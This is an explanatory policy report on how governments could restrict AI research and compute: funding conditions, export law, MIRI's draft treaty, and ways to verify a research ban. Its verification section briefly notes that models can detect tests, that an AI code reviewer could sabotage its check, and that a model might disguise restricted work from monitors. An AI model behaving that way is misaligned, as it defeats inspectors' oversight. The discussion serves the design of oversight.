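# Options for regulating AI research: restricting primary research, applied research and access to compute

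## What are the three levels at which a government could restrict AI development?

A government that wants to slow, steer or stop the development of new and more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can restrict three things: primary research, which produces new methods; applied research, which uses known methods to build particular models; and access to the computing power that both require. Much of the law on AI instead governs its use, such as whether an employer may screen applicants with an algorithm or a campaign may publish a fabricated video. Supporters of restricting development have different goals, ranging from a permanent halt to some extra time for preparation.

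### What goes into an AI model

The three technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power (or "compute"), which specialists call the AI triad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper written partly by staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes data as the raw material and compute as the engine that processes it. Algorithms are the instructions for that processing, including the model's design and training method. People are a further input because they devise the algorithms, prepare the data and run the machines.

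Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

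Developers measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would take more than 3,000 years to train the model. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would take about four months.

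Algorithmic progress means better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

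Better algorithms do not come from thought alone, however. Researchers have ideas, and they need compute to find out which of the ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a rule halved research compute and left labour alone, progress would fall to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former rate. The exponent is one modeller's estimate, and a different value would change the result. The more important point is that a limit on compute also partly limits research, even if it doesn't apply to the big training runs that attract most attention. The newsletter writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of a developer's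 total research and development compute.

### The levels and their borders

| Level | What a rule restricts | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Primary research | Work that seeks new methods or principles of AI, with no particular product in view | A ban on publishing new model architectures |
| Applied research | Work that uses known methods to build, improve and test particular models and systems | A licence to train models above a certain size |
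| Compute | Access to the chips and data centres that supply computing power | Export controls on advanced chips |

A rule can use a measure from one level to restrict activity at another. Many licensing proposals apply above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, but restrict applied research. The developer may own any number of chips and needs permission only for what it does with them. Data has no separate row because rules on data mostly work as conditions on training, such as a ban on training with material about biological weapons.

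Governments already have a standard vocabulary for kinds of research, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, maintains so that statisticians can count research spending consistently. Its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines basic research as work to acquire new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but towards a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes or improve old ones. In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies a class of polymerisation reactions does basic research, one who optimises one reaction to give a useful polymer does applied research, and scaling up the optimised process is experimental development.

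AI fits this scheme badly. The OECD distinguishes the types by how far off the application is and how broad the range of possible applications is. For the polymers, both criteria give the same classification, since the most general study is also the furthest from application. A new AI method can be ready for use within months and useful almost everywhere, so it looks like development by the first criterion and basic research by the second. Training a large model resembles scaling up a chemical process, but it is also an experiment from which the developer learns new things about AI. The OECD acknowledges that the types are rarely clearly separate even in other fields, that the same staff may do all three kinds of work, and that the research component of software is hard to identify because advances there are generally incremental.

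For AI, it is more useful to separate the search for new methods from the use of known ones. Developing a general-purpose training algorithm is primary research, even if a company pays for it and hopes to profit. Testing the next version of a chatbot is applied research, although the OECD would class much of it as development, or not as research at all.

This line is also blurry. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) tried to separate work that makes AI more capable from a company's other research, and they acknowledge many edge cases. One difficulty is that running a model can itself be research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which makes inference an input to new methods. A distinction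 that works well enough for statistics may also fail in law, because companies have little reason to misdescribe a project in a survey but a strong reason to do so when they face a ban.

The three levels are a way of ordering options, not a legal category, and other people divide the options differently. The campaign group PauseAI uses four levels, and a law-school primer discussed below uses seven stages. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on "entity-based" regulation, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, instead of using the properties of models as the main trigger. Such rules could apply at all three levels at once.

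### One method, followed through the levels

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. It is an architecture, or plan for how the parts of a neural network connect, that lets the network weigh each word in a passage against the others in parallel, while the leading designs of the time processed text step by step. The researchers tested it mainly on translation. That looks like applied research by the OECD's criterion of purpose, though the transformer had the effects of a basic discovery. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to what was available before. The transformer then let developers turn compute and data into capable models much more efficiently. OpenAI built its GPT series on it (the T stands for "transformer").

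A rule on primary research would have applied to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* proposes to disallow the publication of new training architectures, citing the transformer as an example. Such a rule would have been difficult to apply, because an official in 2017 would have had to recognise that a paper about translation would become the foundation of almost everything that followed in AI. A ban would also have kept the method from translators and biologists, as well as from the makers of chatbots. Google could have gone on using the transformer in private unless the rule also covered research inside companies.

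A licensing rule for large models would not have affected the paper. It would have applied only some years later, to the few organisations with enough money to try training a very large transformer. A university group with a small model would have carried on as before. By then the method was public, so refusing a licence would have stopped one model in one country but not the technique. A developer with better algorithms might also have achieved the same ability while staying below the threshold. That danger is no longer hypothetical. According to IT之家, Anthropic earlier supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

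A rule on compute would have determined who could buy or rent chips by the thousand, but it would not have applied to the paper or to any particular model. The transformer would still have been invented, since that didn't take so many chips, but the large models would have come later, or from fewer companies, or from other countries. The rule would also have affected people who wanted the chips for something unrelated to transformers.

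### Why earlier rules are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) generalize that last point in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper of the Institute for Law & AI. They divide the path from chip production to harm into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, the businesses that deploy applications, supporting platforms, and users. They argue that a rule is blunter the further upstream it applies. A chip maker cannot know whether a buyer will model the climate or design a weapon, so a restriction on chips affects both uses, whereas a platform can forbid one use and allow another.

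Curl and Rozenshtein base their reasoning on how much context is needed to identify a harm. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever makes it, so a rule can apply early without considering circumstances. Whether a fabricated video is deception or satire depends on who shows it to whom, which only someone downstream can judge. They add that harms of the first kind are rare, because most capabilities have both good and bad uses. They also acknowledge that targeting specific uses is difficult. Someone must monitor and assess each use, which may be impractical at scale, and some offenders are anonymous or abroad. In such cases, enforcement may work only at the level of the chip supply, which has few producers.

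PauseAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same chain. A rule on usage relies on the good conduct of perhaps millions of people, and a rule on deployment relies on that of far fewer developers, while a rule on hardware and algorithms makes a dangerous model difficult to build as well as illegal. The two positions are less opposed than they seem. An early rule stops more work because it is less able to separate dangerous work from harmless work, so its merit depends on how much of the work it stops was dangerous.

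The bluntness of compute restrictions also depends partly on their design. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, so that controls apply to industrial quantities of specialised chips. A moratorium on new data centres has no such exemptions. As felipecalerof points out, it would hold back narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, along with the general-purpose models that prompted the worry.

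Primary research is hard to place in this sequence. Curl and Rozenshtein put it with model building at the fourth stage, well after chips, whereas PauseAI puts algorithms beside hardware at the start. PauseAI's placement fits the order of events better, since a method has to exist before anyone can train a model with it. Rules on methods are also blunt for a separate reason. Chips can at least be sold to one buyer and not another, but a method has no fixed use, and nobody can ration it once it is public.

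### Which level suits which aim

Some advocates want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate of inference. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building such systems. Compute is the natural level to restrict for this aim, because hardware is easier to count than ideas, and because the feared harm does not depend on the user's purpose, so it matters less that compute limits are imprecise. But hardware and algorithms keep improving while a cap holds, and a gap opens between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. felipecalerof calls this gap an overhang and argues that it makes the cap steadily harder to enforce, because more and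 more actors become able to break it. A government would eventually have to relax the cap or restrict the underlying progress too. A permanent halt therefore tends to require restrictions at all three levels, including on research that a temporary slowdown could leave alone.

Other people want to give safety research, or society at large, months or years to catch up, and many of them now speak of "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes this from a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it. Pacing means choosing how fast development goes, and Leicht complains that nobody has settled what that would involve in practice. One reason for pacing, according to Kaplan, is to avoid a process in which AI systems improve their successors without human oversight while researchers remain unsure how to align them. Larsen and Dean observe that slowing development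 requires either reducing an input or making developers use their inputs less efficiently. The best target for this aim is probably the work inside the leading companies, above all the compute they use for experiments. A ban on publication would do little, because the companies could keep advancing in secret. A six-month pause that ends before the dangerous period begins may add no useful time, and the overhang could make progress faster afterwards.

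A government worried about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, has less reason to restrict primary research or compute. The harm depends on who can use a model with a given ability, so rules on training data, testing and release address it more directly than rules on chips. Compute limits can miss the danger altogether because, as Sastry and colleagues warn, a narrow model may be dangerous yet need little compute. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend that policymakers strengthen defences where they can, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws, before they try to keep capabilities from people who would misuse them. If they are right, the best response to much misuse is not a restriction at any of the three levels.

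The last aim is to keep a lead over rival countries, which requires rules that restrict rivals but not the home industry. Controls on chips suit this aim because a seller can refuse particular buyers. Keeping new methods secret could also help. A domestic licence or training cap works against the aim, at least until rivals accept the same limit. This aim conflicts sharply with the others because export controls leave a country's own companies free to build whatever they can, which is what people who fear superintelligence want to prevent.

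## How could a government restrict primary AI research?

A government can intervene in how AI research is funded, carried out, and published or shared with colleagues, using instruments that range from conditions on grants to prison sentences. The United States already uses the milder ones, mostly to protect research from foreign rivals. The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours a halt to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary.

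### Conditions on money and review before publication

The mildest option is to attach conditions to public funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes conditions that American agencies already impose, such as disclosure of outside ties, security training and a bar on joining certain foreign talent programmes. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that Congress has also barred defence money for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed entities. These conditions concern researchers' partners rather than the subject of their research. A government could go further and refuse to fund work on new training methods, but this would barely affect the companies that build frontier models, because they fund their own research.

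Review is stricter because it can also apply to private work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a system in which researchers in sensitive areas register their plans with an authority before they start and submit their results before they publish. Automated classifiers could do much of the checking, which would make the process faster than the reviews that ethics boards and drug regulators already carry out for medical research. Registration matters because reviewing papers alone would miss any method that a company doesn't publish.

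### Export rules and the exemption for open research

Export law can restrict conversations between colleagues in the same building. If an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States, the law treats this as an export, known as a "deemed export", and may require a licence.

US export controls largely exempt open science. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, sets out the exemption in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Technology that arises from fundamental research is outside the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The regulation defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, provided that the researchers have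 not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Research aimed at a practical product can therefore qualify, although the OECD would not call it basic research.

The exemption has limits:

- It does not cover controlled technology that somebody gives to the researchers so that they can do the work.
- A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or briefly delay it to protect a patent. Broader limits on publication end the exemption for as long as they last.
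- If a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result can come under the regulations.
- Limits on the citizenship of the research team also end the exemption, according to guidance from LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The exemption therefore depends on whether research is shared openly, not on how dangerous it is. A team that finds a way to train a model with half the compute needs no licence to publish the method worldwide, but if it keeps the method secret, it may need one before telling a foreign colleague. This protects secrets without burdening universities, but it is the reverse of what a government would want if it hoped to stop new methods from spreading. To use export law to stop that spread, the government would have to remove AI methods from the exemption. There is a precedent, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* note that published encryption code is not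 automatically exempt in the way other published information is.

The government can also act against a single company by letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. The department soon exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some named organisations, Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the requirement entirely on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

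That order concerned finished models, but a similar letter about an unpublished training method could stop a company's foreign researchers from working on it. Such a letter could also come quickly, since the head of BIS told Congress that the June letter had needed no review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported. A standing rule has proved harder to keep. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for model weights, but the government never enforced the rule that contained it, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) acknowledges. The government removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

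### Secrecy and prohibition

A government could classify certain research findings, making it illegal to publish them even if the researcher took no public money. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design this way. A related law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets agencies forbid an inventor from disclosing a patent application or using the invention.

Classification allows research to continue in secret, so it mainly suits a government that wants to keep a lead over rivals, and the lead may not last long. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Scher expects secrecy to delay a forbidden project at first but not to provide lasting assurance.

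A government that wants the research to stop has to prohibit it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, lists a ban on dangerous research into algorithms among its measures for a halt, and grades each measure by how ready it was. Tracking key researchers received the top grade, meaning there were no technological hurdles. Defining and prohibiting the research received the middle grade, meaning it still needed significant effort. The treaty MIRI published four months later is the fullest attempt so far to define and prohibit the research.

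### Why the draft agreement restricts research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because better methods would undermine their agreement's cap on the size of training runs, and they describe three ways this could happen.

The most predictable kind of progress is the steady accumulation of small improvements. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

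Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute required about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. Governments would at least have time to see steady gains weakening the agreement, but a jump might come with little warning.

Finally, somebody might find an alternative to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies today's AI systems. If the alternative needed few chips, an agreement built around chips would give little protection against it.

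These are good reasons to doubt that compute limits alone could sustain a long halt. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also concludes that restraint for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. But the three reasons together imply a very broad ban. A government would have to restrict routine engineering inside companies to stop the steady gains, and stop papers whose importance nobody has recognised yet to prevent a jump. It would also have to restrict work outside machine learning to block a new approach. The commentary on the draft mentions brain-inspired AI and older, rule-based methods as possible targets. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage to other fields, but accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

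### What the draft would forbid, and who would decide

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or "dramatically reduce" the compute required
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, outside monitored data centres, or for evading the limits on training
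- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office called the Research Controls division would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but the national government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and they could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it either. The list is long because a company in one country might otherwise employ someone in a second to run experiments on chips in a third, and each government could say that the offence took place elsewhere.

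The draft gives no criterion for choosing between the two classes, so the choice depends heavily on who makes it. Each member country would send a representative to the division, which would answer researchers' questions and could propose changes to the categories. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

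This procedure could respond quickly to a surprising discovery, unlike a fixed list in a treaty. But a researcher might find that a project had become unlawful overnight. And because a lasting change needs both governments' consent, either could withhold it to protect a technique that its own companies depended on.

The draft would still allow and encourage research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

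Article IV adds a list of approved training techniques. Anyone who trained a medium-sized model would have to show the code to American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that it used only methods on the list. Small training runs would need no approval, and the agreement would ban the largest. A new technique would be forbidden in monitored training until the technical body approved it, rather than allowed by default, as is usual. Inspectors would only have to recognise that a method is not on the list, not predict where a line of research will lead. Recognising an unlisted method may still be difficult if somebody has disguised it.

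Each country would also create or empower an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues don't specify the penalties but think they may need to be severe. They suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

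### Three test cases

Suppose a doctoral student finds a new optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts a network's weights after each error, and it needs 30% less compute on small image networks. The subject is clearly sensitive, because the draft's definitions list optimisers among the methods used to create frontier models. But 30% is hardly a dramatic reduction, so the student could probably continue under the plain words of Article VIII.

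Three independent savings of 30% together cut the compute needed to about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), as much as a whole year of the progress that the agreement is supposed to stop. The ban would therefore fail at its first purpose if the division permitted each small gain, but prohibiting them all would ban much of ordinary machine-learning research. The commentary on the draft is closer to a full prohibition, since it would cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. This does not match the article itself, and negotiators would have to choose between them.

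The student also could not tell how important the discovery was. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly in large ones, and a study which found that the benefit of several major innovations depended on the scale of training. To find out whether the optimiser mattered, someone would have to run the larger experiment that the agreement restricts.

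Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and many people hope it will help make AI safe. Suppose a team invents a tool that shows what a model has already learned from each training example. Safety researchers could use it to look for dangerous knowledge, but developers could also use it to train models faster and more cheaply by skipping examples that teach them nothing new.

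Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research. It restricts work based on its effect, so a large enough saving would make the tool restricted whatever the team intended. That is awkward for an agreement meant mainly to give safety researchers more time, but an exemption based on purpose would be worse, because any company could describe its efficiency work as safety research. The controlled class is probably the best answer. The team could continue under supervision and the division could decide what to release, though other safety researchers might have to wait for the tool or do without it.

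A hospital that trains a network to find tumours in medical images with known methods is the easy case, because the work has one application and needs no new technique. If the model were large enough to need approval, the technical body could presume in favour of approving it or grant a special exception for medical technology.

The case becomes harder if the hospital's engineers invent a new network design along the way. Researchers published the U-Net in 2015 for outlining structures in biomedical images, and it later became a central part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The transformer was likewise introduced for translation before it was used more widely. A regulator could ask whether a design also works in unrelated fields, but somebody has to try it there first, and by then the paper may be public. The draft's exemption protects an application well, but it protects a new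 method only until somebody finds a more general use for it.

### Can a ban work without a precise definition?

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work) would slow research even if people could physically evade it. Researchers generally want to publish, and they want society to regard their work as good or at least harmless. A ban would take away both rewards. Benson-Tilsen suggests, for example, that it could be a crime to pay somebody whose job description explicitly mentions making AGI. A company could rename the job, but it would then find it harder to tell recruits and investors what it was doing.

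Benson-Tilsen also doubts that vague boundaries would make restrictions unworkable. Courts already decide whether a killer intended to kill, though nobody can observe intent directly. A company founded to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city would presumably be in legal trouble long before it bought any uranium, even if its staff had only done mathematics.

Scher informally estimates that criminalisation would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement, and no experiment supports it. A reduction is plausible among salaried scientists at well-known companies. Criminalisation would be less of a deterrent to staff on a secret state programme, because their own government would protect them. Deterrence might also matter less with time. *The Closing Window* points out that restrictions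 aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. For that case, Barnett and colleagues include a rule that AI models must not help to speed up AI research.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a lawyer replied to Benson-Tilsen, arguing that if a law bans AI that could cause human extinction, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. Society can tolerate vague definitions in ordinary criminal law because a wrong verdict does not end civilisation. The lawyer also expects that a ban on AGI would follow the model of European product-safety law and rely mainly on fines. Companies would then do as much as the law allowed, as multinationals do with tax, and might avoid 80% of what the law was meant to achieve.

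The lawyer proposes banning measurable precursors. Nuclear agreements use thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer offers only illustrations, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to systematically deceive people. Anyone who crossed such a threshold would be liable, regardless of intent.

The draft agreement is partly open to this criticism because it defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But, much as the lawyer recommends, it also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that aim.

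The remedy works much less well for primary research. Evaluators can test the abilities of a finished model, but a new training method has none to test until somebody trains a model with it. An idea has no measurable threshold comparable to the 8 kilograms. The draft's list of approved techniques comes closest to setting a clear limit, but it restricts the use of methods, not their discovery.

How much this matters depends on the ban's aim. A ban that people only partly obeyed could still provide more time, which is all that Benson-Tilsen's argument requires. It would not be enough for someone who believes, as MIRI does, that a single violation could kill everyone. A ban with less room for failure needs a more precise definition of what it covers, and primary research has no precise definition.

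Scher accepts that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and he leaves open exactly which research would be banned. His proposal that researchers register their plans in advance partly avoids this problem. If researchers had to obtain a ruling before they started, a forbidden project could go ahead only if the authority misjudged it or somebody evaded registration. A court could establish evasion without deciding what the research might have led to, so researchers would not face prison for failing to foresee the consequences of an honest idea. The authority would still make mistakes about which projects to allow, and it would need to define the field in which people had to register. That definition could be much cruder than a definition of dangerous research, but a crude definition would also cover many harmless projects, which would have to wait for a ruling.

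## Could anyone check that restricted research had stopped?

A ban on research deters people only if they expect someone to notice violations. Governments that agreed to a ban together would each suspect the others of continuing the research in secret. Scher's June 2026 study examines how one government could become justifiably confident that people in other countries were obeying, and leaves aside which research to forbid.

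The answer depends on who might cheat, and Scher considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project would have competent security and perhaps secret data centres, and inspectors might not know it existed. Established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have a lot of expertise, but they generally obey the law and are easy to find. Rogue academics and others with few resources may act from conviction. They would probably make slow progress unless they found a wholly new approach to AI.

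Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy, rather than by using results from trials.

| Group | Number | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled work environments |
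| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models |
| Keeping dangerous resources from spreading | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing today's algorithms and data |

Inspectors could test whether new AI models had improved, but even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher ranks such tests eleventh of the twelve measures for declared organisations. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a result could only suggest that inspectors should look further. Most of the other checks therefore concern people, documents and chips.

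### How five of the checks would work

To encourage whistleblowers, an authority would offer a confidential channel, a reward and protection from retaliation. If someone inside a secret project reported it, the authority would compare the report with other intelligence before asking to inspect the site. Scher models the reward on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft agreement would also grant asylum to informants and their families and void any contract that forbids them to speak.

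None of this needs new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates human sources of this kind as highly feasible within a year. The reward is harder to carry over, because a secret state programme pays no fines that could fund it. Governments would have to find the money elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues concede that offering rewards may look like paying citizens to defect.

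Inspections that follow a tip are another weak point, because the draft requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, though no state has ever used that power.

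Known companies are easier to check because governments can put auditors inside them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work on site at AI companies, with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could search this material with AI agents, start with the jobs that used the most compute, and question the staff responsible. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the equipment exists.

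Companies would be reluctant to open their files to a rival power. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets, which is plausible but doesn't help with government laboratories. Under a copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that classified sites would stay closed. Someone replied that a refusal would justify pressure or sabotage, as it does when a country bars inspectors from a uranium enrichment plant. That works for a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but not for a small site that nobody knows about, because inspectors would never ask to enter it.

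Auditors also can't read everything, and Scher ranks AI-assisted code review above them. A declared company would have to pass all its code through an AI reviewer, perhaps along with experiment logs and research documents. If the reviewer found signs of restricted work, such as a novel training algorithm, it would report them to human inspectors and keep the company's other secrets private. Programmers already use similar tools to catch bugs.

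Inspectors could trust the AI's review only if they had proof that it covered the right code every time and that nobody had tricked the AI. Scher also considers that the AI itself might sabotage the check. Its verdicts would also be only as clear as the rule it applied, which is a particular problem where safety research and capability research overlap.

If researchers had to register their plans in advance, auditors and reviewers could compare those plans with the actual work. Scher ranks registration only seventh of twelve, because it mainly prevents people from breaking the rules by accident. Someone who intends to break them can choose not to register the project.

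The remaining check is for inspectors to review training code in monitored data centres, much as in the draft agreement. Every method in the code would have to be either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The inspectors could then rerun some of the declared work to check that the chips had run the reviewed code.

This check makes a secret discovery hard to exploit. A hidden team might invent a better method on a few chips, but to build a powerful model with it they would want a large cluster, and inspectors would be watching most of those. Inspectors wouldn't need to find the team, so this is probably the most promising idea in the study. However, it can't cover a secret data centre, and it would become less useful if better methods kept shrinking the cluster that a powerful model requires.

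### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Other companies, including Anthropic, don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of them are critical. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

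Wider definitions give far larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

If that is right, governments could interview a large share of them. Under the draft, officials would also track where such people work, so they might notice if several well-known specialists left their jobs at once and did not reappear. But lists of contributors are a rough guide to who can invent new methods. Because they cover people who advance today's kind of AI, they are also of little use for identifying who might come up with a different kind.

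A ban would shrink the field. Scher informally guesses that research would continue at 1–10% of its former effort. For a field of 5,000 staff, that would be equivalent to 50 to 500 people, about as many as may be critical to frontier development now. Those who carried on would be the most determined or have a government behind them, and inspectors would find them hardest to catch.

### Small experiments and automated research

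Small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, so a team must eventually test its method on many chips, which makes the team easier to detect.

However, early work can be almost impossible to detect. Scher notes that about half of the innovations in two well-known models took less hardware than eight H100s, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that governments will be unable to find hidden chips, but will still be able to monitor known ones even if a violation needs fewer and fewer of them.

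Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, and either could reveal it. If AI systems could do the research, it would need only chips, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

AI companies are already moving in this direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour, though this figure measures running time rather than useful output. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

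Later figures are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR that AI will automate more than 99% of such tasks by 2032.

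Automation would weaken the checks that depend on people. A project staffed mostly by AI has few employees who might report it or accidentally reveal it in an interview. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Watching software all day is much less objectionable than watching a person. Classifiers could scan every input and output of the models on monitored chips and flag AI research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so this would give high confidence that restricted research had stopped only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A user or a model might also disguise the work. Governments could instead let chips run only approved models, but they would then have to show that an approved model can't do restricted research, and nobody can yet show that reliably.

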